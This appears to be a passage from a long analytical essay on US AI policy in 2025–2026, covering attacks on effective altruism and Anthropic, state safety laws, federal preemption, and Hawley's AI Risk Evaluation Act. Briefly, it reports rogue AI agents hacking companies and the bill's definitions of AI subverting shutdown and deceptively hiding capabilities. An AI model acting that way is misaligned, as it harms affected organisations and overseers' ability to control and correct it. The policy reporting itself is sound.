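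The plan continued work on dangerous models. Anthropic praised it for strengthening safety testing and called for strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. Sriram Krishnan, who helped write the plan, soon began attacking the "AI safety industrial complex".

The White House also supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill. It argued that 50 sets of rules would sow chaos and slow innovation, according to Axios' *New AI battle* (2025). Anthropic called the moratorium "too blunt". In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025), its chief executive objected that the moratorium would have stopped states from acting and offered no federal rules instead.

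In July the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. Nearly every Republican must have voted against it, so its defeat cannot be attributed to a movement that Krishnan would describe as an ally of the left.

### Sacks against Anthropic

After the moratorium failed, Anthropic became the only major AI laboratory to endorse SB 53. On 13 October its co-founder Jack Clark published an essay arguing that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

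Sacks's post was about market power, and he could have made the same complaint about a company with no ties to effective altruism (EA). Krishnan made the ideological criticism. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Krishnan shared one of Sacks's posts and wrote that the EA and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. Krishnan also accused safety groups of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

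The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. In a reply to Sacks quoted by Gizmodo, Clark said that working with start-ups had changed the company's views on regulation and on the importance of a federal standard. In a longer answer published on 21 October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had always preferred one national standard to a patchwork of state laws, but that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. He also wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption.

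The exemption largely addresses the complaint about start-ups, because few of them can afford to train very large models. Amodei overstated the exemption, however, since SB 53's lighter duties also apply to smaller companies that train such models.

It is harder to answer the charge that a law can help one large company against other large companies if it already does most of what the law requires. That would explain why Anthropic supported SB 53 and its biggest rivals did not. But the rivals may have just disliked regulation, and nothing in Sacks's post helps decide between the two explanations.

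Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and disclosed that his venture capital firm had invested in it. Sacks answered by calling him a leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks" against Trump. That accusation had no bearing on whether Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture. The journalist Albergotti judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He also reported that Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator, thinks Anthropic's staff are sincere but the company is hypocritical for building what it warns about. Their sincerity would not rule out capture, because a company can benefit from a rule its leaders believe in.

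A *New York Times* investigation found that Sacks was well placed to profit from Trump's policies, according to Nusca's *It’s good business to be the U.S. AI and crypto czar* (2025). In *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve*, the consumer group Public Citizen cited the newspaper's count of at least 449 stakes in companies with ties to AI and called on him to resign. Sacks said the accusations were unfounded, and his lawyers accused the newspaper of ignoring the ethics guidance he had received, according to The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict of* (2025).

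These investments do not refute Sacks's argument that 50 sets of rules would burden start-ups, just as Dustin Moskovitz's grants do not refute the arguments for AI risk.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex" and the map of donors

In November Sacks widened his attack from one company to the whole field, this time focusing on effective altruism. He claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured Americans' distrust of AI with "propaganda money". As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

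For information about funding, he relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes her map of the "AI existential risk ecosystem", which includes hundreds of university laboratories, non-profits and blogs. Weiss-Blatt traces much of their funding to four donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried. She estimates that they have spent more than $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest source.

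An earlier tally shows what goes into such a total. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), Weiss-Blatt put the movement's money at $1.6 billion, and two items account for about 90% of it:

- roughly $780 million in Open Philanthropy grants under three headings: advanced AI, global catastrophic risks, and building capacity to deal with such risks;
- $665 million that the Future of Life Institute raised by converting a donation of cryptocurrency.

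The first figure includes technical research and recruitment as well as campaigning. The second is what one institute received, which may be far more than it has spent. Weiss-Blatt does identify some money that went into reaching the public. Open Philanthropy gave about $7.5 million to Kurzgesagt and $4.3 million to Rational Animations, two YouTube channels that she says make videos for children. Rational Animations acknowledged discussing with its funder how a video might lead viewers into an "intellectual rabbit hole". The two grants come to $11.8 million, less than 1% of the $1.6 billion.

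The tally is good evidence that a few donors pay for much of the field. Weiss-Blatt goes further and concludes that the field is a "top down" movement. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a popular blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg it was "more fragmented and less sinister". Organisations can share a funder and a vocabulary without taking orders. To show that the donors direct the field, Weiss-Blatt would need evidence such as instructions to grantees, or grants that ended when a group disagreed with its funder.

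The map cannot show what caused public distrust, because it contains no data on opinion. The poll cannot show this either, because China and the United States differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else that could affect how people see AI. A better test would be whether distrust in America rose after the spending did, and whether people who distrust AI worry about the dangers that the donors paid to publicise.

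The available evidence on the second point goes against Sacks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the strongest. Adelstein likewise thought that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs. Weiss-Blatt herself published an issue in 2026 headlined "The Public Isn't Concerned or Mobilized by AI Doomsday Warnings", according to Reletter's *AI PANIC*. If she is right, years of such warnings are a poor explanation for the distrust Sacks described.

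Politicians heard about AI from voters too. In *To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta*, Perriello (2026) writes that he planned to avoid AI for the first months of his campaign for Congress, but voters raised it at every event in his first week. He is not a neutral source, because he had wanted to talk about AI for years.

The warnings may still have had some effect. Hoes and Gilardi found in experiments that headlines about extinction made people slightly more worried about AI. Safety groups have also changed how they campaign, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that they were paying online creators. If the groups now talk about harms to jobs and children, their spending could influence opinion more than it used to, because the public already feared those harms.

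Sacks had left the government by August 2026, when he repeated the capture charge on his podcast. One of his guests, the investor Gavin Baker, blamed Amodei for the public's hostility to AI. Amodei answered that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Amodei has an interest in denying that his warnings caused the hostility, but his explanation fits the message tests better than Baker's does.

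### The order of December 2025

A month after the "Doomer Industrial Complex" post, on 11 December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Its full text, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives federal officials several ways to put pressure on the states:

- The attorney general had 30 days to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
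- The commerce secretary had 90 days to identify "onerous" state laws. States with such laws could lose part of their federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider similar conditions on other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission would explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
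- Sacks and the president's science adviser would draft a bill for Congress. It could not override state laws on child safety, on most matters to do with data centres, or on a state's own use of AI.

Trump gave three reasons for the order. He said that fifty different regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, that some state laws force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate business outside the state's borders. He did not mention effective altruism, catastrophic risk or Anthropic.

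Sacks had a role in all six sections that assign work to officials, so he was in a position to press his case against the "doomers". That case does not appear in the text, but its absence is weaker evidence than it may seem. An effective altruist's support for a law is not a legal ground for asking a court to strike it down, so a government lawyer would have to rely on an argument such as interference with interstate commerce.

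The only state law Trump singled out was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which addresses a present harm. He said the ban might force models to produce false results. Laws on catastrophic risk were also vulnerable, because the commerce secretary had to look for laws whose disclosure requirements might violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 consists largely of such requirements.

Researchers of present harms and people who fear catastrophe therefore both had reasons to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move towards preemption since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

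Congress then took up a version that critics of "doomers" had less reason to like. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California's SB 1047 would have required only one audit a year. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, notes that the draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law.

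House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and trade unions and consumer groups also opposed it. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The sponsors had evidently concluded they could not get preemption without offering some regulation of the most advanced models.

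### Bores, the RAISE Act and Illinois

Technology investors also tried to influence elections, mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC. A super PAC is a campaign group that can raise unlimited money as long as it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the group had raised more than $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by June 2026. Its donors include OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

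The group's top target was Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly and a former computer engineer. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for companies that build the most advanced models, and then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Newsday (2026) attributes the campaign against him to anger over his AI legislation.

The RAISE Act became law in 2025, but the governor did not sign the version Bores had first written. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes duties much like those in SB 53. From January 2027, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, a tighter deadline than California sets for most incidents. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as in California.

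Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Public First Action, a super PAC linked to Anthropic, spent around $11 million supporting him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026) puts combined spending at $27 million, which implies that his supporters spent about $19 million, more than twice as much as his opponents.

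Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act, because several well-known candidates were running and the attacks had made Bores more popular. Axios warned against treating his defeat either as proof that the industry's money worked or as a reason for other candidates to drop AI safety.

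The New York race was also the only one up to then in which super PACs from both sides had fought each other, according to Fortune (2026). Across the country, groups that favour regulation had spent nearly $28 million by late June, and groups that want less of it had spent $22 million. Sacks's complaint about money in AI politics was therefore better founded in 2026 than when he made it. But the safety side now included an AI company, the industry's side had raised much more than it had spent, and Sacks had started an AI super PAC himself.

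Funding has remained part of the argument about the origins of AI risk concern. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a *New York Post* article on a Bull Moose Project report, which claims that a network around Coefficient Giving has already spent $5.9 billion. That total almost certainly includes spending on causes other than AI safety, since Coefficient Giving reports spending $519 million on AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined.

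Illinois went further than New York or California. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California had dropped that requirement after the SB 1047 veto. Illinois adopted it nine months after Sacks complained of a "state regulatory frenzy" and seven months after Trump threatened states' federal funding.

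### Whether the critique drove preemption

The critique's influence is easier to trace here than in the earlier cases, because officials with power over AI policy were making it themselves. The timing suggests they had chosen the policy first. The White House supported the moratorium before the Senate vote in July 2025. Sacks's widely discussed post on the "doomer" debate, covered in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), came in August, and his charge against Anthropic came in October. The December order then pursued the same goal as the moratorium by other means. Sacks and his colleagues may have held these views earlier, since the critique had been circulating in Washington since 2023. But the reasons the White House gave for the moratorium applied to any state law on AI, whoever had proposed it.

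The administration had enough other reasons to want to preempt state AI laws. Investors and many companies disliked state regulation, and Republicans objected to rules on algorithmic discrimination. Sacks himself usually argued for preemption by citing competition with China, which he called the only country able to beat the United States in AI.

The results did not match what any group of critics wanted. Investors got an executive order but no act of Congress, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterm elections. Scholars who study AI's present harms saw the president attack Colorado's discrimination law while states kept passing laws about catastrophic risk. The critique was most useful to the administration in explaining its defeat in the Senate. Sacks could blame the spread of state laws on one company and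 a few donors, although almost every Republican senator had voted to let states keep passing them.

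## The critique of transhumanism as a case for regulation

Sacks and Krishnan tried to discredit new AI rules by attacking the ideology of people who warn about AI. Senator Josh Hawley, who had helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws, demanded new rules and criticized the ideology of the people building AI.

### Hawley's speech

In his prepared remarks to the National Conservatism Conference in Washington on 4 September 2025, Hawley argued that money alone could not explain the "religious fervor" of AI's loudest advocates. He thought the real motive was transhumanism, which he traced to "the eugenicist Julian Huxley". In 1957 Huxley had written that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took this to mean that an elite would direct human evolution, and that farmers and construction workers, who live by physical labour, would have no place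 in the result. He concluded that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

Hawley's argument is weakest in connecting Huxley to the present. He named no living transhumanist and gave no evidence that today's executives share Huxley's views about which people matter. But he also said that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". If that is true, the builders' beliefs hardly matter. His case then rests on the claims that AI will destroy jobs and make technology companies even more powerful, which a listener can assess without knowing anything about Huxley.

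His demands followed from those claims:

- Most jobs should be reserved for people, and only humans should drive, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment.
- Americans should own their data and be able to sue companies that use it.
- Companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine, and the government should inspect all frontier AI systems.
- Chatbots should meet strict technical standards that protect children, and states should stay free to pass their own laws.

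Hawley did not mention extinction or AI escaping human control in his speech. Even so, when someone posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader recommended building alliances with people like him to slow reckless work on AGI.

Conservatives were divided. WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI* reports that several other speakers denounced transhumanism, and that on the same day President Trump sat next to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta at an event down the street. The American Conservative replied that transhumanism was a "fringe notion" and that treating it as conservatism's main enemy was silly. That reply weakens Hawley's account of motives more than it weakens his demands, since a trucker can lose his job to a company whose founders have no interest in transhumanism.

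### Hawley compared with Gebru and Torres

Gebru and Torres had published a similar history 17 months earlier. They too began with eugenics, gave Huxley a central place and accused a small elite of contempt for ordinary people. But their history continues through the Extropians, the rationalists and effective altruism (EA), so it implicates many of the people who warn about AI. Hawley's history skips from 1957 to today's billionaires, which let him attack the people building AI without criticizing those who warn about it.

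Their objections also differ. Gebru and Torres think AGI is too undefined to test, and they worry most about marginalised groups. Hawley objects on religious and national grounds, saying that people are "creatures, not deities" and that the American republic depends on the common man. A self-driving truck, for example, is the kind of well-scoped system Gebru and Torres recommend, because a regulator can compare it with human drivers, but Hawley would keep it off the road no matter how safely it drove.

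There is no evidence that Hawley borrowed from them. His speech does not mention Gebru, Torres, TESCREAL or effective altruism, and anyone who looks up the history of the word "transhumanism" will soon find Huxley. The right also had its own critics of transhumanism, such as Joe Allen, who had made it his subject on *War Room*, the programme hosted by Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. Conservative media are a likelier influence on Hawley than an academic journal, but he did not mention Bannon or Allen either, and nothing in his legislation points to their campaign.

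### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill on 29 September, 25 days after the speech. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Their developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

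The programme would collect data on how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident", which means an actual or attempted case of:

- loss of control, for instance when a system pursues goals its designers did not intend or subverts a shutdown mechanism;
- "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for instance by hiding what it can do;
- weaponisation by a foreign adversary or terrorist group;
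- a threat to critical infrastructure;
- "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets".

The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) said the bill would require developers to get the department's approval before releasing a system. The bill's text requires less than that, because it sets no standard that a system has to pass. If testers found that a model could help terrorists attack a power grid, the developer would get a formal report on the risk, but the bill itself would not stop the release. SB 1047 would have barred the release if the risk was unreasonable.

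The bill's broader measures would need further laws. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence, up to "potential nationalization". The programme would end after seven years unless renewed.

The bill takes up only one of the demands in Hawley's speech, the inspection of frontier systems. It refers to scheming, loss of control and "existential threats to humanity", which are the concerns of AI safety researchers. It doesn't mention transhumanism or reserve any jobs for people. Hawley's press release, quoted by FedScoop, gave national security, civil liberties and labour protections as his reasons. Hawley had thus used an origins critique to win over a conservative audience and then proposed a law based largely on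 AI risk concern.

### Is effective altruism too close to the companies?

A year later, critics on the left and among AI safety advocates were also questioning the beliefs of people at the AI companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade", and a senior employee there supported his warning.

Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepted that such people were sincere but called them "ideologues" whose shared rationalist beliefs made them poor guides. He thought the companies would abandon any promise that became inconvenient, and he did not trust the Trump administration to regulate them. He wanted opponents to slow the industry by fighting its data centres. His origins critique ends in a demand for less AI, even though he does not expect a superintelligence to kill anyone.

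Karpf also claimed that rationalists want the industry to regulate itself, or at least to write the agreements that governments then enforce. That doesn't match what several AI safety groups were asking for. Six days after his article, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined others in a letter urging the Senate to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. The signatories included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute, as well as Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the conservative-leaning Institute for Family Studies.

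In November the charge that effective altruism was too close to industry appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that publishes many advocates of AI safety. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement was also too willing to let AI inherit the future, and wanted humanists to lead instead. The magazine had also published an article by Dan Hendrycks, whose own center had been a target of the origins critique during the fight over SB 1047. In it, he judged AI companies by the philosophy of their staff, warning that utilitarians among them might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Torres had similarly warned policymakers in 2024 about longtermists who would accept posthuman successors.

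A donor who has invested in Anthropic, as Dustin Moskovitz did, has a financial reason not to fund a campaign to stop it. But groups he helped to fund have supported rules the industry disliked, such as SB 1047. A harder test of EA donors' independence would be whether they would fund a campaign to stop Anthropic from training its next model.

Gyauch-Lewis (2026) made a different charge in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in The New Republic, that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted. This charge concerns why rich people liked effective altruism, and it could be true even if the safety groups they fund are independent. The article came out after the Trump administration had begun attacking the movement, so hostility to Trump did not make every critic on the left sympathetic to effective altruism.

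### The argument for existing law

In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) thought Coxon's warning had set off a "mass panic" in which nobody could make sound policy. They asked, "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They suspected that AI companies were calling for a slowdown partly because they were burning through investors' money. They also objected to Dario Amodei's suggestion that the biggest firms should be allowed to coordinate their approach, which they saw as the beginning of a cartel. The suspicion is reasonable, since rivals who agree to slow down together may also be protecting their profits.

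Two weeks later, testimony at a hearing Hawley chaired on "rogue" AI agents supported this view but also partly countered it. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm testified that the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices, along with state tort law, could already hold AI companies to account. But he warned that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard written for human perpetrators. He therefore wanted Congress to adopt strict liability, which makes a developer pay for harm even if it took reasonable care.

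If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and a patient dies, ordinary negligence law requires the family to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence. Strict liability would remove that burden. Neither rule would help much after a catastrophe that killed thousands, because the damages could exceed everything the company owned. Existing law can therefore deal with many present harms, but it is a poor substitute for testing a model before its release.

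Three of the five witnesses ran AI safety organisations (METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project), so Hawley was evidently willing to take advice from that field.

### What became of the bills

The AI Risk Evaluation Act was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, favoured a "light" regulatory touch, according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025). In June 2026, Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* still listed the referral as the bill's latest action.

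Attacks by AI agents then revived interest in the bill. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that Hawley planned to investigate OpenAI's role in a July cyberattack on Hugging Face. Solender's (2026) *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* quoted a letter in which Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote, arguing that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the November election. Semafor reported that only a different bill, by Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Senate majority leader John Thune, had a chance before 2027. Everett and Gold's (2026) *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* reported that even the bipartisan talks had stalled by 29 September.

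Hawley's bills on more familiar harms made uneven progress. He and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims over harm from AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. At the time of his 2026 hearing, he was also planning a bill to make companies liable for recklessly designed agents. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, got furthest. The Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0, Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* reported, and sent it to the full Senate in May 2026. There is no sign that any of these bills had become law by December.

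The speech clearly shows the critique's influence, since a senator used the critique to call for inspections and proposed them within a month. The timing, however, weakens the case that it changed policy. *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end* reports that Hawley and Blumenthal had already proposed licensing AI developers in September 2023, so the attack on transhumanism was another argument for a position that predated it. Regulation suited both populist conservatives, who wanted developers restrained, and people who fear loss of control. Scholars of present harms could welcome the attention to jobs and civil liberties, though the bill does not specifically address discrimination.

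Other explanations account for most of the rest. Hawley had distrusted large technology companies for years, and in 2026 he and Blumenthal based their argument on the agent attacks rather than on ideology. The case for the GUARD Act did not depend on whether anyone in Silicon Valley held transhumanist beliefs. Parents whose children had died or harmed themselves watched the committee vote to advance the bill, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office.

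## The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism, September 2026

While Hawley and Blumenthal were asking congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, the Trump administration was telling the public that demands for such laws came from effective altruism (EA). David Sacks had been making that argument since 2025. In September 2026 the Pentagon made it too, a political adviser to the president set it out in a memo, and the president called the fear of AI a hoax.

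### From a resignation to a campaign

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage that gives large models most of their abilities. According to *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026), he left Anthropic on 8 September with a public warning that AI might kill everyone, adding, "This is not a marketing stunt." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade.

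On 12 September Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown so that work on preventing risks could keep up with the models' capabilities. He also wanted independent audits of AI companies and international cooperation on rules. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed on social media that the pace should slow. All four statements came within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The four had practical as well as theoretical grounds for concern, because AI agents had recently hacked several outside companies.

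Trump answered on Monday 14 September. He called Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was speaking at a summit run by *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said. "The whole thing is a hoax." He repeated the charge in three posts on his social network that day and called himself the nation's "Hoax Buster", according to Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026). He also asked why the heads of AI companies would ever want regulation (Stan, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, 2026).

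Early that week the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Scribner reported that Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" ideology with deep roots lay behind the demands for AI safety. A second post, on 16 September, showed Trump with a raised fist and said that the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country", according to *P(doom)*, an article for Imperial College London's student newspaper (Mathur, 2026).

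The next day, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported in Semafor that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The article's illustration is a post from @DoWCTO, which also published the "Americanism" slogan. The account's name refers to the department's chief technology officer, which links the posts to Michael's part of the Pentagon but does not establish who planned the campaign.

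Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission". *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) quotes this alongside the September posts, but it reads more like a complaint from an earlier dispute that year between Anthropic and the Pentagon over the limits the company set on military use of its models. That dispute was about who decides how the armed forces use a commercial product, and a company with no opinion about human extinction could have set the same limits. Some of the Pentagon's hostility to effective altruism therefore probably predates the argument over a slowdown.

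### The memo about Amodei and the speech at the UN

In the week of 21 September, a memo on EA began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a Trump political adviser who did not work at the White House. The adviser wrote that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo lists Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who built the EA network. It also mentions abortion, veganism and civil rights for digital minds, without directly connecting any of them to Amodei.

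Altman, Musk and Hassabis had also asked for a slowdown, so Amodei's position on AI can't fully explain why he became the main target. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies considered him an easy foil because of his politics as well as his focus on safety. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting between Amodei and the president because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird."

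On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He added that the people warning about AI were "the very same people" who had said global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) traces that remark to a 2018 UN report, which warned of the dangers of warming beyond 1.5°C but did not predict that everyone would die. The accusation also fits longtermists poorly, since they generally consider AI a greater danger than climate change.

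Less than an hour before Trump spoke, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" of AI, drawing on a UN scientific report that found a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight. Trump left room for some supervision. *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice.

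### The argument at its strongest

Shyam Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the armed forces. His essay in The Free Press on 14 September gave a fuller argument than the slogans. *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (Sankar, 2026) called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". Sankar wrote that effective altruists rank all needs by a common calculus that gives no priority to one's own country, species or generation, and that their money reaches both the institutions that build AI and those that want to govern it. He argued that Americans would therefore lose access to an important technology on the advice of people whose values most of them do not share. He compared these advisers to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims special insight into the future and a right to make others comply.

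Sankar has a point when a policy gives up benefits now to reduce a later risk. In an invented example, a one-year slowdown lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 but delays medical advances that would have saved a million lives. The lower risk saves an expected 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today, so a government that counted only them would reject the slowdown, while one that also counted trillions of future people would accept it. Voters are entitled to know which calculation the government's advisers are making.

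The values matter less as the danger grows. If the slowdown lowered the risk by one in 1,000, it would save an expected eight million people already alive, and both governments would accept it. For anyone who believes Hubinger's 10% estimate, that reduction is only a hundredth of the danger. An American nationalist who gave no weight to foreigners, shrimp or future generations would still want to prevent a disaster that would kill every American.

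The comparison with Lenin is weaker, because Lenin's vanguard took power by force, whereas Amodei asked for auditors and international rules, which Trump was free to refuse. Sankar's employer also stands to gain from rapid AI adoption, and readers may reasonably consider that along with the fortunes he writes about.

Matthew Petti of the libertarian magazine Reason was more concerned with the effects of regulation. In *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is Making AI Less Safe* (2026), he argued that rules meant to keep AI out of dangerous hands would put it under the control of an unaccountable monopoly. He said that the government would need tyrannical methods to enforce a ban on uncontrolled research, and that the public would understand AI less well and lack the tools to defend itself against people who misused it. His main example was *AI 2027*, a pair of scenarios by well-known figures in AI safety.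 In the happier one, the US government forces the AI laboratories to merge under presidential control, and a benevolent AI eventually runs a world government.

Petti's worry about secrecy would be serious whoever proposed the rules, because outside researchers cannot check a system that only a few companies are allowed to study. But a scenario is not necessarily a policy proposal, and safety groups have supported some laws that increase openness, such as California's SB 53, which makes companies publish how they manage risk. Petti also questioned whether AI could outdo people at every kind of task, improve itself beyond control or keep a destructive goal as it became more intelligent. Legislators need answers to those questions, and the answers do not depend on whether effective altruism exists.

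Petti took part of his analysis from Émile Torres, including the acronym TESCREAL and the description of the quarrel between AI companies and "doomers" as a "narcissism of small differences". Torres would support a possibly permanent moratorium, while Petti thinks a ban on uncontrolled research would be tyrannical. The scholars' critique had reached the American right in recognisable form, though none of the officials' statements mentions Torres or the acronym.

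The officials made two charges that are hard to reconcile. A hoax is a deliberate deception, but Michael and Sankar described people driven by an ideology, who presumably believe what they say. Coxon's decision to quit his job is easier to explain by belief than by deception. Trump's question about why executives would want regulation suggests a third possibility, regulatory capture, which executives could pursue even if the warnings were true and they held no unusual philosophy.

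### Replies

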